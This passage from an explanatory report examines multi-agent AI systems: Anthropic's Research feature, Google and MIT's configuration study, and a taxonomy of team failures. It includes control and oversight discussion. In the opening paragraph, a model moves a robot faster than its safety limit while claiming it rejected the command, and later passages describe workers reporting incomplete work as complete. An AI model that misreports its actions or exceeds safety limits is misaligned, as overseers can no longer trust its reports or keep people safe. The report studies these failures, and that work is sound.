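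The models' replies also did not reliably report what the robot did. With a person 0.6 metres away, the rules limited the robot to 30% of its maximum speed, but GPT-4o-mini moved it at 50% while replying that it had rejected the command. In another run, Gemini 2.5 Flash called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its reply, which left the robot unresponsive. Bajrami and colleagues recommend using ordinary monitoring software, independent of the language model, to enforce fixed limits on speed and distance and to cut off endless loops.

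*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's newer orchestrator, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can halt a humanoid when a person comes near and resume once the area is clear. It also reports that the model locates key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That may be precise enough for tidying a shelf, but not for avoiding a collision. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, finds that existing benchmarks test decisions to stop and reaction times in simulation or video, but not the full delay between a hazard and a real robot's response.

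## Anthropic's Research feature: a lead agent delegates to other agents

Research is a feature of Anthropic's chatbot Claude that answers questions with a report that cites its sources. A lead agent plans the work, creates worker agents that search at the same time, and combines what they find. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the design and its early problems in detail. The lead agent decides how many workers to create for each question and what each should do, whereas the warehouse robot had a fixed set of agents.

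### Calling an agent like a tool

Schmid (2026), in *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, describes an ordinary tool call as the simplest of four ways to delegate: the tool starts a worker agent, and the worker's answer comes back as the tool's result. In the format used earlier for the object detector, such a call could look like this (an invented example):

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
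    "name": "research_agent",
    "arguments": {
      "objective": "Find out why car makers ran short of chips in 2021",
      "output_format": "One page, with a link for each claim",
      "sources": "Company filings first, then news reports",
      "boundaries": "Leave out shortages after 2021"
    }
  }
}
```

According to Anthropic, every worker needs four inputs: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task.

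Unlike the detector, the worker agent receives a goal and then chooses its own search terms, judges which pages to trust and decides when it has found enough. Two identical calls can therefore lead to different searches and different reports. Approving a call to the worker also means less than approving a call to the detector, because the person sees only a task description and can't know what searches will follow.

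### From the question to the cited report

In its tests, Anthropic asked the system for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Given such a question, the lead agent first plans its approach and saves the plan to a memory outside its context window. Otherwise the plan could be lost when the system cuts the history off at 200,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write text.

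The lead agent then creates worker agents, typically three to five at once. For this question, it might give each worker a different group of companies. Each worker has its own context window, which holds only its own searches. The worker searches, often with several tools at the same time, then assesses the results, looks for gaps and adjusts its next query. When it finishes, it sends its findings to the lead agent.

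The lead agent waits for all the workers to finish before it continues. It then combines their findings and decides whether it needs more research. If so, it can change its strategy or create more workers. Once it has enough, the system passes the findings to a separate citation agent, which searches the documents and the report for the passages that support each claim. The user then receives the report with its citations.

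In Anthropic's test, the team of agents found the correct board members by splitting up the question, while a single agent that searched for them one after another failed. Anthropic also reports that running workers and tools in parallel cut the time needed to answer complex questions by up to 90%.

### Separate context windows

A worker may read dozens of pages but send the lead agent only a few paragraphs. The podcast OCDevel cites an example from Anthropic in which a worker read about 6,100 tokens of files and returned 420, about 7% as many. The lead agent can therefore have workers read far more text than would fit in its own context window.

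Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, argues that the real value of a worker agent is in keeping material out of the orchestrator's context, rather than in speed, because everything in that context competes for the orchestrator's attention. Willison, a software developer who writes about coding agents, gives the example of a worker that runs a program's tests and reports only the failures, which keeps the long test output away from the main agent.

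Separate context windows also make the workers more independent. If one worker starts from a bad source, the others don't have that source in their context and may find better ones. But the lead agent depends on the workers' summaries, which can leave out important details. If a test runner runs only half the tests and reports "no failures", the lead agent can't tell from that report that the other half were skipped.

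As a partial remedy, Anthropic suggests that workers save results such as code, long reports or charts to files and send the lead agent references to them. The original then survives even if the lead agent's summary leaves something out.

### The gain and its price

Anthropic reported that, on its internal research test, a team of its 2025 models with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. This is presumably a relative gain, in which case a single-agent score of 40 would correspond to a team score of about 76. Anthropic did not publish the actual scores.

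The team also costs much more to run. According to Anthropic, an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The team therefore uses about 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, as Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out.

Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to this extra spending. Its evidence comes from BrowseComp, a test from OpenAI in which agents look for information that is hard to find on the web. There, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, where variance measures how widely the results are spread:

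$$1 - \frac{\text{variance left after predicting performance from token use}}{\text{total variance}} = 0.8$$

Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised the explained share to 95%. The 80% and the 90.2% gain come from different tests, so the 80% doesn't mean that four fifths of the gain came from tokens. It does make it likely that a single agent with a larger token budget would have closed some of the gap. Anthropic doesn't report such a comparison, so its figures can't separate the benefit of dividing the work from that of doing more of it. Kim and colleagues later compared a single agent with several multi-agent configurations under controlled conditions.

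Anthropic also found that performance improved more when it upgraded the model from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 than when it doubled Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

### Problems in operation

At first, the lead agent wrote short task descriptions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Each worker had interpreted its instructions reasonably, but the instructions had not divided the work clearly. Anthropic then prompted the lead agent to write fuller descriptions.

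Early versions also created as many as 50 workers for a simple question or kept searching for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic added rules of thumb to the prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten workers for complex research.

The agents preferred websites written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic papers. People caught this fault, which the automated tests missed, and Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the prompts. Several workers with the same model and prompt could share such a preference, much as the robot's two monitoring agents could both overlook the same spill.

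Small changes to the lead agent's prompt could alter the workers' behaviour unpredictably. Anthropic concluded that developers have to understand how the agents interact, not just how each one behaves. A developer who edits only the lead agent's prompt therefore has to retest the workers too.

Users sometimes complained that the system had missed obvious information. At first Anthropic could not tell whether the agents had searched for the wrong words, chosen poor sources, called a tool that failed or gone wrong in some other way. Repeating the question helped little, because agents can take a different route each time. Anthropic then began recording full traces in production, which let its engineers diagnose and systematically fix such failures.

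The lead agent could not correct a worker that was still running. If a worker misunderstood its task at the start, the lead agent could not detect this until the worker's report arrived. Workers also could not coordinate with each other, and one slow search could hold up all the agents. Anthropic expected to eventually let agents work without waiting for each other, but warned that this would make it harder to combine results and contain errors.

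### From prompted to trained coordination

The rules on how many workers to create are a workaround for a lead agent that judges this badly. Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that developers would stop writing such rules and train models to decide when to create other agents, how to divide a task and how to resolve conflicts. It compared the rules to "let's think step by step", a phrase people added to prompts to improve a model's reasoning until training made it unnecessary.

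Su and colleagues' Orchestrator is an early example of trained delegation, but it made its calls one at a time. Training a lead agent to run workers in parallel is harder. If a team of five produces a wrong answer, a single low reward is not enough to tell whether the lead agent divided the task badly or one worker misread a page.

Training would also change how people direct the system. Anthropic's engineers can read the rule about two to four workers and replace it with a stricter one, but they can't read or edit a model's learned habit in the same way. The software can still impose a hard limit. For example, the agent builder from ClickHouse, a database company, allows an agent to list at most ten worker agents and limits a chain of delegation to five steps, according to its documentation, *Subagents*.

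Other products now allow looser arrangements than the Research feature does. Groth (2026), an app developer, reports in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* that since the summer of 2026 an agent in OpenAI's Codex app has been able to start other agents in separate conversations and send them messages. Before that, he copied bug reports between agents' conversations himself and tried to remember which agent was changing which part of the code.

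Delegation has also become a way to save money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports Anthropic's figures for a team in which Claude Fable 5, an expensive model, plans the work and cheaper Sonnet 5 workers carry it out. On BrowseComp, this team reached 96% of the performance of Fable 5 working alone, at 46% of the cost. In 2025, a team with the same structure clearly beat its lead model working alone. The two results come from different tests, so they are only weak evidence that a team adds less as single agents improve.

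### The case for a single agent

Epoch AI assumes in its forecast that most economically important tasks split into parts that need little shared context. Some developers doubted early on that splitting tasks was worth the trouble. Neubig makes the case for single agents in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, which apparently predates the Research feature. He draws on his work on OpenHands, a framework for software development agents.

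His example is CodeR, a system that fixes bugs with five agents. A manager plans, and the others reproduce the bug, locate the fault, edit the code and verify the result. The verifier can't locate the fault again to check the repair, because only another agent has the tools for that. If the agent that located the fault passes on a summary, the editor may lack details it needs. Developers also have to maintain five prompts or programs instead of one.

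Neubig proposed one agent with general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web. Joining all five prompts into one for this agent is simple, but a long prompt costs more and can distract the model. The agent could instead look up only the instructions it needs at the time, which Neubig still regarded as an open research question.

By October 2026, Anthropic was advising many of its business customers to use a single agent that starts with only short descriptions of its tools and skills (written instructions for particular kinds of work) and loads the full versions when it needs them (*Building agents*, 2026). In comparisons across several companies, this design often produced better results than a team of agents, often at lower cost and with less delay. *Building agents* reports that one customer measured roughly twice the speed. Anthropic does not name the customers, and it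 sells the platform they build on.

The teams that did badly often copied the company's organisation chart. Each department built its own agent, and a central team put an orchestrator on top. Some companies ended up with hundreds of overlapping agents and no clear owner. Each department tested its own agent, but nobody maintained a test of the whole system. One company had about a dozen specialist agents behind a single customer service and struggled to make them respond in a consistent style.

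Anthropic still recommends worker agents in three situations: when a single agent performs measurably worse because its context is too full, when several tasks can run in parallel in fresh context windows, and when one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions. The Research feature is an example of the second, and Anthropic still uses worker agents in it. The third is consistent with the earlier finding that an agent with many similar skills chooses among them less accurately.

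Removing a worker agent can also remove a safeguard. Cornelißen (2026), in *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, a German summary of the guidance, describes a support system that became faster when its developers merged the agents. But the merged agent answered a question about a delivery date itself, whereas the old system would have checked with the shipping specialist. Anthropic therefore advises developers to merge one agent at a time. It also advises them to run each test task several times, because in one example a new fault appeared in only one of two runs. Cornelißen also cites tests by the evaluation company Vals AI, in which teams of agents cost much more but hardly improved the results.

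### Control through the lead agent

The user of the Research feature instructs only the lead agent, and an instruction reaches the workers only if the lead agent includes it in their task descriptions. This makes the system harder to direct than it looks. If the user asks for company filings only and the lead agent leaves this out of one description, that worker may rely on news articles. Restricting a worker's tools is more reliable than repeating instructions. According to its documentation, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a built-in worker called Explore for searching code without changing it, and lets developers set tools and permissions for workers they create.

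The lead agent can't easily supervise its workers because it receives their reports without the work behind them. If a worker skips ten companies but presents its list as complete, the report may not show the omission. Missing workers can cause the same problem. ClickHouse's product silently skips deleted worker agents, so the developer has to plan for the gap.

A product can let people see what the worker agents do directly. Groth has his orchestrator open a visible conversation for each piece of work, so he can read what an agent did as well as what it reported. Anthropic's engineers monitor patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions but, to protect users' privacy, not the contents of individual conversations. This monitoring can reveal that a lead agent creates too many workers, but it is less likely to reveal that a worker misread a page.

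Citations help a reader trace a claim in the report to its source, but the reader can't use them to find out why a board member is missing. An investigator would have to open the worker's trace to see whether it searched for that company at all. The investigator would also need to know which version of the system handled the question, because Anthropic updates it gradually, with old and new versions running at the same time.

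Stopping the system should be simple, since all the workers belong to one request and one lead agent. A stop command has to end the lead agent and any workers already searching, but Anthropic does not describe how a user's command would reach the workers. Anthropic built the system to resume from the point where an error occurred, so the software must also distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash. A late stop does little harm here, because research is mostly reading. In Claude Code, where workers can change the same files, a late stop could leave a program half rewritten.

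## Google and MIT's comparison of five configurations

Anthropic's figures for its Research feature don't show whether a team of agents does better because it divides the work or because it does more work. To find out, Kim and colleagues at Google Research, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave teams and single agents the same instructions and tools and roughly the same computing budget. They varied only the language model and the configuration, meaning who may message whom and who decides.

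The current version of the study has 260 runs. In each run, one model in one configuration works through one benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. On average, the teams did no better than the single agents, but they did 81% better on one benchmark and 70% worse on another.

### Five ways to arrange agents

Kim and colleagues define an agent system by four components:

$$S = (A, E, C, \Omega)$$

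$A$ is the set of agents, $E$ is the environment they share, and $C$ is the set of links along which messages can pass. $\Omega$ is the orchestration policy, which determines how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether an orchestrator can override a worker, whether agents keep their memory between rounds, and when the work ends. $C$ and $\Omega$ together make up the configuration.

| Configuration | Links | How the system reaches a result |
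|---|---|---|
| Single | None | One agent answers |
| Independent | $\{(a_i, a_{\text{agg}})\}$: each agent to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the outputs without comparing them |
| Centralised | $\{(a_{\text{orch}}, a_i)\}$: the orchestrator to each worker | The orchestrator assigns work, checks the reports and combines them |
| Decentralised | $\{(a_i, a_j) : i \neq j\}$: every agent to every other | The agents debate in rounds to reach agreement |
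| Hybrid | The centralised links plus some between workers | The orchestrator decides, but workers also exchange messages |

The Research feature is centralised because its workers report only to the lead agent. In the main experiments, the independent and decentralised systems each had three agents, and the centralised system had an orchestrator with three workers.

### Counting the links

A centralised system has the shape of a star, with the orchestrator in the middle. If $n$ is the number of agents, including the orchestrator, the two basic patterns have this many links:

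$$\text{star} = n - 1, \qquad \text{all-to-all} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Five agents need 4 links in a star and 10 if every agent can message every other. Fifty agents need 49 and 1,225 links, respectively.

The star is convenient for a person who has to read the messages, because the orchestrator sends or receives every one. If it sends one assignment to each of 49 workers and each sends back one report, the orchestrator's trace contains all 98 messages.

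With all-to-all messaging, the amount of reading depends on whether the agents use a shared channel or private messages. If each of the 50 agents posts one message per round to a shared channel, a person can read all 50 in one place. If each agent writes privately to every other agent, they can produce 2,450 messages in a round. Each agent's trace contains at most 98 of these, so the reader needs either all 50 traces or software that records every message centrally. Even with a shared channel, any message may have influenced any agent, which makes a single agent's answer harder to explain.

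These differences matter mainly in large systems. Multiplying the study's messages per turn by its turns per task gives about 11 messages per task for each of the centralised, decentralised and hybrid systems, few enough that a person could read them all.

### The experiment and its budget

Kim and colleagues used three models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmarks cover financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, web search, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. The first four benchmarks have 45 runs each, and the last two have 40 because Anthropic had withdrawn one of the models by then.

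The table gives averages for each configuration. A turn is one step of reasoning and response, and the last column shows the share of tasks solved across all six benchmarks.

| Configuration | Turns per task | Overhead (%) | Messages per turn | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.466 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58 | 0 | 0.370 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285 | 0.39 | 0.463 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263 | 0.41 | 0.477 |
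| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515 | 0.24 | 0.452 |

The overhead is easy to misread as a count of messages. Kim and colleagues calculate it from turns:

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{T_{\text{team}} - T_{\text{single}}}{T_{\text{single}}} \times 100\%$$

The centralised system has an overhead of $(27.7 - 7.2)/7.2$, or 285%. The independent system has an overhead of 58%, although its agents exchange no messages.

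The configurations may not have had equal token budgets. Kim and colleagues report that they matched the maximum number of steps and gave every configuration the same reasoning budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per task. But they report that the centralised system had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the single agent. Since the two solved almost the same share of tasks, the centralised system must have used about three times as many tokens. The matched budget may have covered only reasoning tokens and excluded those used for messages and repeated prompts.

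Two later papers raise similar doubts. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) points out that the study describes no limit that would stop a system once it had used up its tokens for a task. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), which presents a method for comparing teams with single agents fairly, classifies the study's budgets as approximately matched. A loose match favours the teams, which took more turns, so their gains are less convincing and their losses more so.

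### Why finance divides well and game planning does not

The teams did best on the finance benchmark and worst on game planning. These are the shares of tasks solved, averaged over the models:

| Configuration | Finance | Game planning |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.349 | 0.568 |
| Independent | about 0.55 | 0.170 |
| Centralised | 0.631 | 0.282 |
| Decentralised | 0.609 | 0.332 |
| Hybrid | 0.604 | 0.346 |

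On finance, the centralised system scored 0.631, which is 80.8% (28 percentage points) higher than the single agent's 0.349. On game planning, the independent system scored 0.170, which is 70% (40 points) lower than the single agent's 0.568.

In one of the published finance traces, a single agent researching a merger first searches the web for news and gets superficial results. It then searches company filings, makes little progress, and spends turns 3 to 7 going from one source to the next. In the centralised system, one worker looks at regulation and news, another at the filings, and a third at the merger's effect on the companies' operations. None of them needs another's findings to start, and the orchestrator combines their three reports.

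The example task in the game is to craft a wall from a stone called diorite. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves six pieces of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall, all in three turns. The centralised system has one worker look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall. Looking up the recipe takes only one step, and every agent can already see the inventory, so the first two workers add nothing except messages. If the system has a fixed token limit, those messages also use up tokens that the agents need for planning.

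Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states a condition under which messages cannot help by adding information:

$$I(Y; X_1, \dots, X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0$$

$Y$ is the correct answer, $X_{\text{shared}}$ is what every agent sees, and $X_1$ to $X_K$ are what each agent sees privately. The formula means that the private material adds no information about the answer once the shared material is known. The inventory fits this description, whereas the finance workers bring back different documents. The result strictly applies only to agents without outside tools, and a team can still gain from thinking longer about the same material.

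Agents with different information can also fail. In an experiment with one open model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent a different part of the evidence. The debating agents scored worse than random guessing among four answers.

The explanation from the traces is plausible, but Kim and colleagues did not measure in advance how well each task divides. They gave each benchmark a complexity score, but finance (0.407) and game planning (0.419) scored almost the same. The score also depends partly on how the teams performed, so it isn't independent evidence of why they succeeded or failed. Someone building a system for a new task would have to judge from the task itself whether its parts depend on each other.

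On the other four benchmarks, the best multi-agent configuration performed much closer to the single agent. It did 9% better on web search, 6% better on office work and 2% better on command-line tasks, but 2% worse on software repair.

### Two measures of error amplification

The study's most quoted finding is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. In a January 2026 post on Google's research blog, under the heading "Architecture as a safety feature", Kim and colleagues described these figures as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, but the paper defines them differently.

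Kim and colleagues analysed the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work arises when coordination between agents fails. The paper defines this measure in words but gives no formula. The decentralised system scored 7.8 and the hybrid 5.1.

The paper also defines a task-level ratio, which compares how often a team and a single agent fail:

$$A_e^{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}} = \frac{1 - P_{\text{team}}}{1 - P_{\text{single}}}$$

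$P$ is the share of tasks solved and $E$ the share failed. A ratio above 1 means that the team fails more often. For the centralised system on finance and the independent system on game planning, the ratios are:

$$\frac{1 - 0.631}{1 - 0.349} = \frac{0.369}{0.651} \approx 0.57, \qquad \frac{1 - 0.170}{1 - 0.568} = \frac{0.830}{0.432} \approx 1.92$$

The finance team therefore failed a little over half as often as the single agent, while the game team failed almost twice as often. Kim and colleagues give a typical range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the ratio of a team's failure rate to the single agent's. The average success rates above give a ratio of 1.18 for the independent system and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other three.

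The figure of 17.2 cannot refer to failed tasks. A single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often.

There is still some evidence that an orchestrator catches mistakes. Kim and colleagues sorted the errors by type and found that single agents left out information they needed at rates between 15.8% and 25.2%, compared with 8.3% for the centralised system and 24.1% for the independent one. Contradictions were also less common with an orchestrator. But on average the centralised system failed as many tasks as the single agent.

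The independent system was also an unusually weak design, because its aggregator combined the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed published results for 14 model-benchmark pairs. A single attempt scored 0.670, five separate attempts with a majority vote scored 0.747, and five agents that debated scored 0.715. Agents that never exchange messages can therefore do better than a debating team if the system takes a majority vote on their answers.

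### How far the results predict other cases

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts the share of tasks solved from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. They tested it by cross-validation, fitting it to some of the runs and predicting the rest. It explained 37.3% of the variance in the predicted runs ($R^2 = 0.373$). The version in the January blog post, which used 180 runs on four benchmarks, had explained 51.3%.

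The coordination measures contributed very little to this result. A simpler equation that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. One likely reason is that each configuration has the same values for overhead, messages and error amplification on every benchmark, so these values add little information beyond which configuration is in use.

In the same kind of test, the equation picked the best configuration in 87% of cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. This is good evidence that the equation can rank configurations for another model on a benchmark it already covers, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for a new kind of task, because the runs set aside for testing came from the same six benchmarks. The 87% figure also doesn't measure how much a correct choice improves performance, and the choice hardly matters when two configurations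 differ by a single percentage point.

The equation was less accurate for newer models. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, it predicted that the hybrid system would be best at web search, with a share of 0.560. The hybrid system reached between 0.39 and 0.44, while the best configuration for each model reached 0.48 to 0.50.

### The 45% rule

The study's main practical advice is that extra agents rarely help once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The threshold comes from two terms in the equation. One is the effect of adding agents, 0.040, and the other, −0.236, describes how this effect changes as the single agent gets better. They cancel out at:

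$$P^*_{\text{single}} = \frac{0.040}{0.236} \approx 0.17$$

This number is in standardised units, which measure how far a score lies above the average, and it corresponds to about 45% of tasks solved. Both terms are uncertain. The effect of adding agents could be zero, and the second term is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarities between runs on the same benchmark. There is stronger evidence that a single agent's score predicts how well a system performs.

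Kim and colleagues checked the rule on software repair and command-line tasks, where it correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether the best team would beat the single agent. Each case had only 20 tasks, so an individual score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Five of the 15 correct predictions depended on a difference of one task. The study also compared the single agent with the best of four teams, which makes it more likely that a team wins by chance.

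Yang and Shi identify a further problem with such checks. The gain from a team is its score minus the single agent's score. If the single agent happens to solve three more tasks by luck, its score rises and the apparent gain falls by the same amount. This creates a downward slope even if the benefit of a team does not depend on ability:

$$\text{measured slope} \rightarrow \lambda\beta - (1 - \lambda)$$

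Here $\beta$ is the true slope, and $\lambda$ is the share of the variance in single-agent scores that reflects real differences. If $\lambda$ is 0.8 and there is no true relationship, the measured slope is still −0.2.

In the peer-reviewed version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) make a narrower claim, calling the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The new title also differs in emphasis from the January blog post, which argued that smarter models would increase the need for multi-agent systems if builders chose the right architecture.

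The original nine models date from 2025. If the rule holds, more tasks will exceed the threshold as models improve. For example, the newer Gemini 3 Flash solved 16 of the 20 software tasks alone, and no team of agents using it solved more. Builders should repeat the comparison when a new model arrives, because a team that outperformed a single agent with the old model may no longer be worth the extra cost.

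### Tests by other researchers

Yang and Shi tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations. Their centralised team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database, and a policy adviser. They limited the total number of tokens the team could write in each conversation.

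The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and about equally well in the other. In two of them, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower, even though the single agent solved only about a third of the tasks and the rule therefore predicted that a team would help. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

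This is strong evidence against that particular team, but weaker evidence against the rule. The orchestrator wrote its orders without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only a quarter of the orders to change data exactly as written. In a small trial, giving the orchestrator the descriptions raised this to 72%, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment. The results also depended on which model simulated the customer. In the case nearest to 45%, using a different model turned the tie into a 10-point gain for the team. When Yang and Shi removed the built-in downward slope, the results were too uncertain to show whether teams help less as the single agent improves.

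*PACE* reaches a similar conclusion about published research in general. In the nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited, a team beat a single attempt by one model in 123 comparisons. In 53 of those comparisons, the advantage disappeared or reversed when the single model could also make several attempts.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares one agent with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts. With the same number of thinking tokens, the single agent matched or beat the teams unless it made poor use of its context. This fits Anthropic's advice to add worker agents when one agent's context is too full.

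The best number of agents is uncertain. Kim and colleagues argue that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning in teams of more than three or four. But when they tried up to nine agents with two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while a decentralised team of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that in web development, tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents and then rose. This doesn't show that eight agents build the best website, because it measures only token use.

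*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a mathematical analysis, lists failures that agents share among the reasons larger teams stop improving. Adding more copies of the same agent would do little about these shared failures, but there are other ways to change a team.

Mixing stronger and weaker models gave no clear benefit either. On web search, centralised teams with mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Within each company's models, teams scored slightly higher, by 2 to 5 points, when the workers rather than the orchestrator used the stronger model. This runs against the practice of pairing an expensive planner with cheap workers.

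The evidence supports using a team of agents when the work splits into parts that can proceed separately, each part brings in different information, and a single agent with the same budget does poorly. A builder can test the last condition by giving the single agent more attempts or a larger token allowance before adding more agents.

### A checkpoint that everything depends on

Kim and colleagues did not test how well people could control the systems, but the links and policies they define have consequences for it.

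A centralised system is the easiest to direct, since people can instruct the orchestrator and let it override the workers. In a debate between peer agents, no agent has that authority, so people have to instruct every agent and then check that the agents don't argue each other out of following the instruction. In a hybrid system, a worker may receive an instruction from the orchestrator and a conflicting suggestion from another worker. This may partly explain why coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over tasks, occurred at a rate of 12.4% in the hybrid system, compared with 1.8% in the centralised one.

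The orchestrator is also a natural place to observe the team and to hold back an action until a person approves it, but only for actions that pass through it. If a worker can send an e-mail or change a file itself, the approval step has to be at that worker's tools.

A central checker may also miss the errors it is meant to catch. In Yang and Shi's team of agents, every database change began with an order from the orchestrator, which could ask the policy adviser first. The team still made wrongful changes about as often as the single agent.

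Finding the source of an error is easier in a star configuration than in a debate. In a star, a wrong figure in the final report came either from the orchestrator or from a worker whose report contains it. After three rounds of debate, the same figure may appear in every agent's trace, so an investigator has to work out which agent introduced it and why the others accepted it.

When the orchestrator in a star stops, the workers receive no new assignments, although they may finish what they have started. If one of five peer agents stops, the other four still have six links between them and can continue. This helps after a crash but makes it harder for people to stop the whole system, because the command has to reach every agent. In these experiments, fixed limits on the number of rounds would have ended the work anyway.

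The same central position makes the orchestrator a single point of failure. Yang and Shi's orchestrator lacked the tool descriptions, and this affected orders throughout the system, whereas a worker without them would have spoiled only its own part.

Success rates don't measure how easily a person can control a system. On web search, the decentralised system, in which agents debate, solved 34.7% of the tasks, and the centralised one solved 31.9%. A builder who looked only at accuracy would choose the decentralised system, but an operator who needs to instruct one agent and approve actions in one place could reasonably accept the lower success rate.

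## Finding the agent at fault and supervising many agents

Developers have to find out which agent to fix when a team of agents returns a wrong answer, and a supervisor has to decide which agent to watch while the team is still working. These problems are linked because the search for the agent at fault begins only after someone notices that something went wrong. Kim and colleagues estimated how errors grow in different configurations but did not test whether anyone could trace an error to its origin.

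### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks, with tasks such as writing software and solving mathematical problems. Six experts read about 150 of the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines. They noted what had gone wrong and grouped their notes into types of failure, rather than starting from a preset list. Several annotators then labelled the same traces separately, compared their labels and rewrote the definitions of the types until they largely agreed.

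Cemri and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance. Their kappa was 0.88. If they would agree by chance in half the cases, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed in 94%. Trained people can therefore apply the finished definitions consistently, though a newcomer might do worse. OpenAI's o1 labelled the larger collection. Its kappa with the human experts was 0.77, so the percentages below depend mostly on labels that are somewhat less reliable than the experts' own.

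| Group | Failure | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8 |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5 |
| | Repeating steps | 15.7 |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8 |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4 |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2 |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8 |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4 |
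| | Withholding information | 0.8 |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9 |
| | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2 |
| Verification | Ending too early | 6.2 |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2 |
| | Checking incorrectly | 9.1 |

Many of these failures could also happen to an agent working alone. The most common one in the middle group, an agent acting against its own reasoning, involves only that agent. Only withholding information and ignoring another agent's input clearly require a second agent, and together they make up 2.7%. They may be more common than that, because an annotator can easily see a repeated step but has to infer that an agent left something out.

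The list also reflects the systems it came from, whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), losing the history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps do not arise in the same way when each agent holds its own context. These three failures make up about a fifth of those in the table.

A developer who finds a mistake in the record of a failed run still has to work out whether it caused the failure, because successful runs can contain the same mistakes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to newer models and found incorrect checks in 66% of the failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash, but also in 14% of the successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 94% and 50%.

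### One failed login

Cemri and colleagues give an example from a simulated set of phone apps. A supervisor agent needed the user's contacts and told a phone agent to log in with the user's e-mail address. The phone agent read in the app's documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it did not tell the supervisor and tried the e-mail address anyway. The login failed, the supervisor did not ask why, and after several more exchanges it marked the task as failed.

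In this exchange, the phone agent withheld information and the supervisor failed to ask for clarification, which are two of the fourteen failures. One sentence from either agent could have saved the task. A developer could change the phone agent's prompt so that it reports what the documentation requires, or the supervisor's prompt so that it asks about errors.

It is less clear which agent was at fault. The earliest mistake was the supervisor's instruction to use the e-mail address, and a correct instruction would have prevented everything that followed. But only the phone agent had read the documentation. If fault goes to the agent that made the earliest mistake, the supervisor is probably at fault, but a developer might reasonably decide to fix the phone agent.

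### Naming the agent and the step

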